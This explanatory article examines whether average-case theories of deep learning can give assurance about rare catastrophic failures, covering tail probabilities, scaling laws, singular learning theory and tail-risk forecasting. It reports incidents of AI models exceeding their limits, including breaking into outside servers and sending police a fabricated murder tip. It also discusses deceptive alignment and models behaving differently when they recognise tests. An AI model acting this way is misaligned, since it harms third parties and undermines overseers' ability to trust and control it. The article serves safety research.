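# Average-case theories of deep learning and worst-case assurance for AI safety

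## Average loss, rare failures and worst-case guarantees

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that builds neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and measures how bad each output is with a number called the loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The language models behind current chatbots and software agents are trained this way, and engineers found most of the details of the process by trial and error.

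Researchers who want a theory of deep learning have mostly looked for laws of typical behaviour, such as how the average loss falls during training or what a random network of a given size does. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that such a theory is already taking shape, and lists a preference for accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds among its common features. People who study catastrophic risk from AI worry instead about the rare input on which an otherwise reliable system does something irreversible, and such an input barely affects an average. How much a theory of averages can contribute to assurance about these cases, and what else could provide it, are open questions.

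### Three quantities

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* poses the problem with an imaginary engineering assistant. (The centre is a nonprofit group that works on the theory of AI safety.) The assistant is a model M, which takes a project description x and returns a suggested action M(x). The input distribution D gives the probability with which each description reaches the model. A catastrophe detector C reads the suggested action and returns 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm, and 0 otherwise. With a loss function ℓ that scores each answer, three different statements about the assistant become possible:

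- Expected loss: E[ℓ(x, M(x))], with x ∼ D. This is the average score, in which each input counts in proportion to its probability.
- Tail probability: P[C(M(x)) = 1], with x ∼ D. This is the chance that a single request from D leads to a catastrophic action.
- Worst-case claim: C(M(x)) = 0 for every x in a stated set S.

The tail probability is also an average, since it equals the expected value of C(M(x)). It differs from an ordinary expected loss in that C(M(x)) is zero for nearly all inputs. The worst-case claim does not involve D. If S consists of exactly the inputs that have positive probability under D, the claim is equivalent to a tail probability of zero, and a single bad input refutes it, however unlikely that input is. If S also contains inputs that D never produces, the claim is stronger.

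The Alignment Research Center assumes that the catastrophe detector has a reasonable chance of catching every catastrophe, that a useful model can exist without ever triggering it, and that running it on every output in deployment would take too much computation. If it took little computation, operators could block whatever it flagged. The centre concedes that nobody yet knows how to build such a detector. A tail probability therefore covers only the harms that the detector recognises.

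The failure rate also changes with the input distribution, often by a great deal. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in security tests that were supposed to run without internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. A first scan covered roughly 141,000 transcripts in which internet access seemed possible, and it found three incidents. A later scan of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds found the same three, a fourth that Anthropic had meanwhile found by other means, and nothing else as severe. That is one incident per 47,000 transcripts in the first collection and one per 120 million in the second. Neither figure is a failure rate for any particular model, because both collections mix models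 and tasks, and fewer than 2% of the transcripts in the larger one showed enough sign of internet access for Anthropic to examine them closely. The figures differ by a factor of about 2,500, almost entirely because of the choice of which transcripts to count.

### A failure with probability one in a billion

Suppose an assistant gives a poor answer to 5% of requests, each at a loss of 1, and a catastrophic answer to one request in a billion, also at a loss of 1. The catastrophic answers raise its expected loss from 0.05 to 0.050000001. A tester who tries a million random requests will measure the average loss with a standard error of about 0.0002, which is some 200,000 times the catastrophic answers' contribution. The test has about a one in a thousand chance of including even one request that gets a catastrophic answer. A second assistant that gave no catastrophic answers but gave poor answers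 to 5.1% of requests would look worse on average loss.

In deployment, even a very rare failure becomes likely over enough requests. If requests arrive independently from D and p is the tail probability, the probability of at least one catastrophe in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁹, this is about 63% after a billion requests and above 99.99% after ten billion. Independence is a generous assumption, since people copy one another's prompts and some deliberately look for inputs that cause catastrophes.

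If the loss for a catastrophic answer is raised from 1 to a million, the expected loss rises to 0.051, a difference that a large test could in principle detect. But the tester has to estimate the average from samples, and 999 tests out of a thousand will still contain no catastrophe and give about 0.05. The remaining test will give about 1.05. Training has the same weakness because stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, estimates the expected loss from small random batches of examples. A batch without a catastrophic input gives no direct information about what the model would do on one. A small average loss can still limit how often a rare failure occurs, but how strict that limit is depends on how heavily the loss counts the failure. The one-in-a-billion figure is an illustration, not a safety standard.

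### Averages over inputs, weights and training runs

So far the average has been over inputs, with the network held fixed. Much of deep learning theory instead averages over the random values the weights could have taken before training. Physicists call an average over the weights annealed, and an average over random inputs with the weights fixed quenched.

The annealed average, taken over random weights, can differ greatly from the value for a particular network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study multilayer perceptrons, networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function to every number. They draw each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. For any fixed input, the annealed average of the output is exactly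 zero, because the last layer's weights are as likely to be positive as negative, regardless of the earlier layers. But a particular network's average output over random inputs is generally not zero, and it varies from network to network. Wu and colleagues set out to estimate this quantity, about which the annealed average provides no information.

Their method takes the weights of a specific network as input, which brings it closer to what safety work requires than an annealed calculation. But they prove only that, for sufficiently wide untrained networks, the squared error of the estimate is small on average over the random draw of the weights. An individual network with unusual weights could still be an exception.

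Results about typical networks also average over training runs, since two runs of the same recipe produce different networks if their random starting weights or order of examples differ. Suppose 999 of a thousand runs produce a model that never fails catastrophically, and one produces a model that fails catastrophically on one request in a thousand. The average failure probability over the runs is one in a million, but none of the thousand models has that failure probability. A company might deploy one of these models in millions of copies. A result about typical networks would usefully show that the model is probably one of the 999, but could not rule out that it is the one that fails.

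### Prediction, explanation and control

A theory of deep learning can serve at least three aims. Prediction means stating in advance what a system will do, or how often. Explanation means identifying the mechanism that makes it do so. Control means making the system behave as required, through training, design or checking. Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. Londoners had tide tables for London Bridge centuries before Newton explained the tides, and his explanation did not enable anyone to control them.

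In deep learning, an engineer can extrapolate a curve of average loss to a larger network without knowing why the curve has its shape. Adversarial training, which aims to control a model's behaviour, also needs very little theory. A red team (testers who play the attacker) searches for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, and developers retrain the model until those inputs become harmless. The Alignment Research Center objects that when the search finds no such inputs, the developers still cannot predict how probable the remaining failures are.

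Safety ultimately requires controlling rare failures, but predicting them is also useful. A credible estimate that a model's tail probability of failure is too high would justify not deploying it, even if no one could explain the failure or train it away.

### Malign and benign failures

Rare failures can also be divided into benign and malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it is not competent to handle, and it behaves erratically or in a way that helps an attacker. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. Benign failures can still kill people where the stakes are high, because "benign" describes the failure's origin rather than its consequences. There will always be new situations, so no one can expect to remove every benign failure. Ruling out malign failures is a narrower aim, and some safety researchers think it is attainable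 even in the worst case.

The distinction affects how large a tail probability one should expect. The Alignment Research Center is especially concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a malign system pretends to be benign during training. Such a system might recognise almost every test, but it would probably mistake one for real use now and then and show its real behaviour. The centre argues that a catastrophic action is too complex for a system to stumble into by chance, so a deceptive model should have a far higher tail probability than a benign one, even if both are tiny. A rough estimate could then be enough to tell them apart. The argument is convincing for harms that take skill, such as designing a weapon, but much weaker for simple errors, such as a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose or a load calculation.

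A 2026 incident shows how hard the line can be to draw. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The model was taking part in an automated test. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had to invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a police site that collects information on unsolved killings. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's report on the instructions, which prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting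 forms. The page gave no description of a suspect, but the model wrote that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the street named there. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. According to the police account in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and alerted the department on 7 October. The department called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic rated the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal, and has switched off live internet access for its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

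The harm was small, but the case has the same structure as the larger problem. The inputs were almost literally a random draw from the web, where pages with a homicide tip form are very rare. A grader that checked only whether the model had completed a plausible task would have counted the run as a success. Any detectors in place did not bring it to anyone's attention for ten weeks. We also cannot estimate a tail probability from this single known failure without a count of comparable runs.

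Anthropic thinks, though it says its view may change, that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which would make the failure benign. The failure was not erratic, however, because the false text was fluent and fitted to the page. A model that wanted to mislead the police could have submitted exactly the same words. Another case in the disclosure is closer to malign. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool that it needed for a scientific analysis people had assigned it. Without being asked to, it broke into the university's server through a flaw it had found and ran commands there.

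### Four views on closing the gap

Researchers disagree about how to get from knowledge of typical behaviour to assurance about rare failures. Supporters of learning mechanics, a physics-like theory of training that predicts aggregate quantities, would first build a theory of typical behaviour and then use it to study the exceptions. Others would forecast rare failures from measured behaviour, by running the model on as many queries as is practical and extrapolating to the far larger number it will receive in use. The Alignment Research Center wants to deduce the probability of a failure from the network's weights and internal structure, without having to find an input that triggers it. Still others think developers should rule out such failures, by training against them, by designing systems in which they cannot occur, or by producing a certificate, a checkable proof that no input in a stated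 set leads to one.

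## The view that a theory of typical behaviour should come first

Supporters of learning mechanics expect a science of neural networks to develop as physics did, starting with regularities in large aggregates and working towards finer detail. The fullest statement of this view is *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, which Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and twelve colleagues published in April 2026. A theory of gases predicts pressure without tracking individual molecules, and Simon and colleagues want a similar theory of training for networks with billions of weights. It would start from the equations of training and predict quantities such as the loss and the statistics of the weights.

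Proponents of this view think a theory of typical behaviour is realistic because researchers can record every weight and every update during training, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like. The obstacle is that billions of quantities interact, and nobody has a simple description of the data.

### Why they prefer averages to bounds

Statistical learning theory, an older tradition, aimed for guarantees. Its typical result is a generalisation bound, a proof that a model's expected loss on new data exceeds its average loss on the training data by at most a certain amount. That amount depends on the number of training examples and the complexity of the class of models that training could have produced. The proof covers every model in the class, including the worst. But the class of large neural networks is so complex that the classical bounds permit almost any amount of overfitting,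 even though in practice the networks do well on new data.

A forum essay, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, describes the experiment that did most to discredit these bounds. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks memorised the labels. One network reached 95.2% accuracy on its training images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, although random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a network that fits random labels perfectly still gets about 90% of new images wrong. A bound that depends only on the type of network and the training method has to allow for this gap of 90 percentage points between accuracy on training images and on new ones, even when the labels are correct and the real gap is far smaller, so the bound is true but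 useless.

Simon and colleagues would give up guarantees that cover every case in return for close agreement with measurements of the networks people train. This gives up less safety assurance than it may seem to, because a generalisation bound limits only the expected loss over inputs, even though it is worst-case over models and often over data sets. Even a tight bound would not guarantee a model's behaviour on every input.

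### Five lines of evidence

Simon and colleagues begin with simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. If a network has several layers but no non-linear functions between them, theorists can calculate the whole course of its training, provided the data and starting weights meet certain conditions. The network learns the strongest correlations in the data first, and ordinary networks tend to learn in a similar order. A rare pattern contributes little to the correlations, so a network of this kind would probably learn it late, or not at all in a short training run.

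The second line of evidence is that networks often become easier to analyse as their width or depth goes to infinity. The third is that networks follow some simple empirical laws. For example, when researchers train a typical network by gradient descent on the full data set with step size η, the sharpness (the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights) rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value.

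The fourth is progress on hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the step size. A scheme called maximal update parameterization, or μP, specifies how these settings should change with a network's width, so engineers can tune a small network and carry the settings over to a large one. The fifth is that different networks often arrive at similar results. For example, image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. The internal representations of language and vision models also appear to grow more alike as the models improve, though Simon and colleagues note recent evidence that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

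The exact solutions mostly concern networks that nobody would deploy. The empirical laws describe large models much better, but often lack an explanation.

### A scaling law worked through

The best-known of these laws are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the model's size and the amount of training data. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token (a word or part of a word), averaged over a text. The loss is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. One extra nat of loss on a token means the model gave the correct token about 37% as much probability.

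Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the most widely used form in 2022. Researchers call it the Chinchilla law, after a language model:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no amount of size or data removes, A/Nᵃ is the penalty for a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the penalty for finite data. A new fit to the original data in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, a = 0.3473 and b = 0.3672. With 20 training tokens per weight, the formula predicts:

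| Weights N | Tokens D | A/Nᵃ | B/Dᵇ | Predicted loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.358 | 0.354 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.161 | 0.152 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.065 | 1.95 |

Each row represents about a hundred times as much computation as the one before. The first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.40 nats and the second by only 0.18. Before training a large model, a company can use such a formula to decide how to divide its budget between model size and data. Nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents from the properties of the data and the network, and Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem.

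### How well scaling laws predict loss

The best recent forecasts are accurate to within one percent. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-physics data and tested it on five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times the computation of the largest model in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%. *InfoLaw* (2026) extends the approach to language models trained on data of mixed quality, some of it repeated. On sizes and mixtures outside the fit, its average error was 0.15% and its largest was 0.96%.

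The plain Chinchilla formula does worse. *Skaling* (2026) set aside 112 of the runs that used the most computation in a collection and predicted them from the runs that used less. The Chinchilla formula was off by about 2.3% on average, and by 3.47% near the most efficient ratio of data to weights. A new formula reduced the overall error to 0.60%. In experiments in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula described the data it was fitted to well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computation between fitted and predicted runs grew. The choice of small runs also matters, and *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) recommends that they cover a range of ratios of data to weights.

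Small measurement errors can also grow in the extrapolation. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) analyses this for a power law fitted as a straight line on logarithmic axes. Suppose the line is fitted to measurements at five evenly spaced scales, and the measurement at the largest is slightly too high. By the usual least-squares formula, a forecast two steps further out is wrong by the same amount as that measurement, and a forecast four steps out is wrong by 1.4 times as much. Extrapolating even a perfect fit relies on the curve keeping its shape, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) warns that a change in the training method or the data can alter the curve.

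These forecasts are impressive, but they predict an average, which a rare failure barely changes. For a model with a loss of 2 nats, a forecast error of 0.15% is 0.003 nats. This is 30,000 times the increase in average loss from a failure that adds one nat on one token in ten million.

### The case for safety, and the theory's limits

Simon and colleagues expect that some regulation of AI will be necessary, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. A theory that identified the important variables would help regulators and developers decide what to measure. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) describes a steamboat boiler explosion that killed ten people at Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron, decades before thermodynamics was developed.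 Hoogland uses this example to argue for theory, but it also shows that useful safety rules can come first.

The other part of the safety case concerns mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers in that field often assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activations, that a mechanism is located in an identifiable part of the network, and that only a few features matter for any one input. Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics can establish when these assumptions hold. Anyone who wants to monitor a model for signs of deception by watching one internal direction would need to know when they do.

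*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, proposes to forecast during training when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that developers can intervene before it does harm. A theory of training dynamics might make this possible without predicting individual rare actions, because the forecast would only require identifying which kind of model the training run was producing. The agenda also warns that arguments about average behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can push a model into rare, unsafe states.

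Simon and colleagues want the theory to include clear limits on where it applies, and they expect it to break down in "many small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases". They accept this in exchange for a simple account of ordinary networks. It is a serious drawback for safety, since a sabotaged model is handcrafted and an attacker's prompt is a special case. With clear limits, we would at least know which systems need other checks.

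### From average loss to rare failures

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory provides the most direct link between average loss and rare failures. It describes Bayesian learning, an idealised process that starts by assigning a prior probability to every possible setting of the weights. After n examples, the process multiplies each setting's prior probability by e⁻ⁿᴸ, where L is the setting's average loss on those examples, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

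Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use the theory to compare two regions of weight space, one around a simple solution that fits the data slightly worse and one around a complex solution that fits it better. The region with the lower free energy has the higher probability. For large n, the free energy is approximately

F = n L + λ log n

where L is now the lowest loss in the region and log is the natural logarithm. The number λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε to the power λ as ε gets smaller. After n examples, settings more than about 1/n above the minimum have lost most of their probability. The surviving volume is therefore proportional to n to the power −λ, and its negative logarithm is λ log n.

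A low λ means that many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. Hoogland's example is a unit that never activates, so the weights on its output can take any value without changing what the network does. A solution that leaves many weights free in this way is simple in the theory's sense.

Suppose that the simple solution fails on a fraction p of the training inputs, and each failure adds l nats to the loss. The complex solution avoids these failures but has a learning coefficient that is higher by Δλ.

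- The failure adds n p l to the simple solution's free energy.
- Avoiding the failure adds Δλ log n to the complex solution's free energy.
- Learning removes the failure only if n p l > Δλ log n, which means p > Δλ log n / (n l).

With n = 10⁹, l = 1 and Δλ = 10, log n is about 20.7 and the threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so failures rarer than about 2 in 10 million can persist. Near the threshold, the training data contain about 207 examples of the failure, and the learner can still favour the solution that gets them wrong. With a trillion examples, the threshold falls to about 3 in 10 billion, almost in inverse proportion to the number of examples.

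The value of Δλ is an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. In a classical statistical model, where the data determine every parameter, λ is half the number of parameters, so a Δλ of 10 corresponds to 20 extra parameters. If avoiding the failure took 1,000 extra parameters, the threshold would be about 1 in 100,000.

Both p and l refer to training, so the formula can give only limited reassurance. A harmful answer may add very little to a loss that only measures how well the model predicts text. If a failure appears only on inputs absent from the training data, p is zero and more data of the same kind will never remove it. A deceptive model that behaves perfectly throughout training also incurs no extra loss. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves present the trade-off mainly as a danger, since training could favour a simple but misaligned solution even when the data fully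 specify the right behaviour.

The result is also about Bayesian learning, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that the two can behave alike. When small networks similar to language models were trained on a regression task, gradient descent first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then settled on one with a higher λ that memorised the training tasks. The theory predicts this order, but the experiment does not test whether the formula gives the right threshold for a rare failure.

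Even for Bayesian learning, the formula may not apply to realistic networks. It is exact only in the limit where n grows and the network stays fixed. The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that, in the worst case, large networks could need exponentially many examples before the formula holds. It gives two cases where the formula seems to fail: a network that learns modular addition, and the approximation of a large weight matrix by smaller ones. In the second case, the formula requires a clear gap between important and negligible components, but the components of real weight matrices shrink gradually. In the comments on another post, *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, defenders of the theory reply that scientists routinely use such approximations outside the limit and that only experiments can show where they work. The general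 trade-off between loss and complexity may well hold despite these objections, but the figure of 2 in 10 million should not be used as an estimate for any real model.

### Critics and replies

*quick paper review*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, gives learning mechanics a mixed review. The reviewer finds it more convincing that some theory will emerge than that it will be broad or useful. So far, the reviewer writes, the field has mostly explained facts that experiments had already established, and engineers working on large language models have found little use for it. The main exception is hyperparameter scaling, as in μP.

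Simon and colleagues anticipate much of this in their paper's section on scepticism. They concede that a theory of large language models is a long way off, but argue that "local theories" of single parts of the process are already useful. Besides scaling laws and hyperparameters, they point to new training algorithms and methods that trace a model's behaviour to its training data. They also note that deep learning's practical success is recent and that most major sciences took decades to develop.

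The reviewer partly changed their mind within days. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* credits the research behind μP with cumulative progress and predictions that experiments have confirmed. But the reviewer agreed, when asked about safety in the comments, that μP is probably not where theory will help.

In another exchange, under *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War. Physics then would have looked inadequate to anyone who wanted to know whether the Sun would destroy the Earth, but it was on the right track. The reviewer answered that physicists by then knew what the Sun was made of and where its energy came from. Deep learning has scaling laws, but only a rudimentary account of how training produces capable systems. The reviewer thinks learning mechanics has lowered its ambitions so far "as to be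 uninteresting".

Some sceptics think that the field needs a theory of data instead, because what a network learns must reflect patterns in its examples. Simon and colleagues reply that it needs both. The reviewer largely agrees, because what is learned from data also depends on the learner, so any account of generalisation has to include the learner. Simon and colleagues also address the objection that AI will soon understand itself without human help. They answer that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can read. In April 2026 they also expected breakthroughs to come from people working with AI rather than from AI alone, but the argument about oversight does not depend on that forecast.

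The reviewer's most serious criticism for assurance about rare failures is that learning mechanics does not try to discover the algorithm inside a particular network, and so cannot be used to audit one. Simon and colleagues do not dispute this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and think that deep learning will probably have to be studied at all three levels. A developer deciding whether to release a particular model would still have to rely on interpretability and behavioural study.

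## The view that rare failures can be forecast from measured behaviour

Forecasting rare failures from test results does not require a theory of how the model works. It is difficult because a test may cover thousands or millions of requests, while a deployment may handle billions.

### What a clean test supports

Suppose a tester draws n requests independently from the input distribution and sees no failures. If the tail probability is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

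(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley.

A thousand trials without a failure support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure probability, and a bound of one in a billion needs three billion such trials. A single failure among the three billion would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a billion. After a million trials without a failure, a failure probability of 3 in a million is still plausible, which would mean 3,000 failures in a deployment of a billion requests.

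The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use, which OpenAI has tried to ensure by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take past ChatGPT conversations, remove the old model's last reply, and let the new model write its own. An automated grader then counts the misbehaviour. Realism matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A detector labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

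In 60 comparisons, the predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold. The team predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, and the actual figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the replay and the real environment. Overall, the replay was no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, though it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half.

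Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. To estimate the risk of such rare failures without running more tests, a forecaster has to extract information from the replies that did not fail.

### How close a query comes to failing

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this by measuring how likely each query was to produce a failure. A language model normally picks its words at random from a probability distribution, so a query that it refuses almost every time may still draw a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The elicitation probability of a query x is

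p(x) = P[B(o) = 1], with o drawn from the model's possible replies to x

where B(o) is 1 if the reply o shows the behaviour in question and 0 otherwise. The tail probability is the average of p(x) over the input distribution, and a few risky queries can dominate it.

To forecast the riskiest queries in a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

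The score rises with p. It is about −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 2.3 for 90%. The survival function S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that its logarithm is a straight line for high scores:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, and a straight line is characteristic of the Gumbel family. The theory does not determine which family a model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues argue for Gumbel by analogy with the scaling laws for training loss, which is a reason to try the line but does not prove that it holds. Drawing more queries is a kind of search,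 as training is, so the best result might improve just as regularly.

The method fits a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. On average, one query in n exceeds the score at which S equals 1/n, so the forecast highest score for a deployment of n queries is the ψ that solves log(1/n) = aψ + b.

### A worked forecast

Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, this example uses a straight line through these two points instead of fitting one to ten. Between them, −log p falls from 13.82 to 9.21, a factor of 1.5. Along the line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides −log p by 1.5 again.

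| Queries | −log p | Score ψ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.0021 |
| 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The riskiest of 100,000 queries would thus produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts. The same line puts the probability that the answer to a random query shows the behaviour at 1.3 in a million. If the model answered each of the 100,000 queries once, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one answer showed it. A plain test of 1,000 queries would have only about a 0.13% chance of catching the behaviour, and if the test found no instances, the rule of three could only bound the probability at 3 in 1,000.

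The gain depends on the line, and small errors in the measurements grow as the line is extended. The forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.039 if the second measurement were 2 × 10⁻⁴, and 0.006 if it were 5 × 10⁻⁵.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract instructions. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the network. They made forecasts from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results from separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

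Their baseline, a log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries as well as risky ones. The table gives the mean error in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the tail | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
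| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The baseline underestimated the highest misuse probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. This is a reason not to infer the tail from the bulk of the distribution. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but the typical forecast was much closer. Overall, 72% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The remaining forecasts raised the average because they were far off, probably by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concern very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02.

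A fixed sentence is a crude proxy for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and checked them for a key term. The mean error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, although these deployments had at most 10,000 queries. When a deployment query reached an elicitation probability of 0.5 but no test query had, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

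The misaligned choices in the table come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying the model's weights elsewhere. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered them with up to 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. The errors are small partly because these probabilities were much larger to begin with. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

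They admit three main limits. The ten highest scores vary by chance from one test set to another. The test set may be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line holds. The forecast also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is false if attackers adapt to the model. The experiments stop at deployments 1,000 times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would cost too much.

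### Whether the tail is straight

Ten points are enough to fit a line but far too few to show that a line is the right curve. Extreme value theory describes the curve with a shape parameter, which is zero for a Gumbel tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. An estimate of this parameter from n points in the tail has a standard error of roughly 1/√n when the parameter is near zero, or about 0.3 for ten points. If the slope at 1,000 queries is kept the same in the worked forecast, a shape parameter of 0.3 would raise the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.017 to 0.20, and one of −0.3 would lower it to 0.003.

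Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that a small sample can give a misleading estimate of a tail's shape. In a pilot with 100 tail points, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to change the tail's shape by 0.28, and a standard goodness-of-fit test did not reveal a problem. With about 15 times as many points, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models takes at least 1,570 tail points from each.

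The same experiments give some support to the Gumbel assumption. Zhou scored the toxicity of replies from four models. After a transformation that removes the scores' upper and lower limits, the estimated shape parameters lay between −0.18 and 0. But these were scores of single replies, not elicitation probabilities. For a second measure of severity, the standard tail model did not fit the scores from any of the four.

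Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method more directly, with worse results. They applied it to toxic prompts from real users and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion weights.

They trace such errors to three sources:

- Chance variation in the highest test scores tends to make the forecast too high when the fit uses ten points in the usual way. This may help to explain why the line in the original misuse experiments overestimated more often than it underestimated.
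- Curvature in the tail can push the forecast either way.
- A rare kind of input that is missing from the test makes the forecast too low.

A kind of input missing from the test is the hardest to deal with, because the test scores may not reflect it at all. If one request in 10,000 is of a kind the model handles badly, a test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. A language model generated all the queries in the original misuse experiments from similar instructions, so they were probably more uniform than real traffic.

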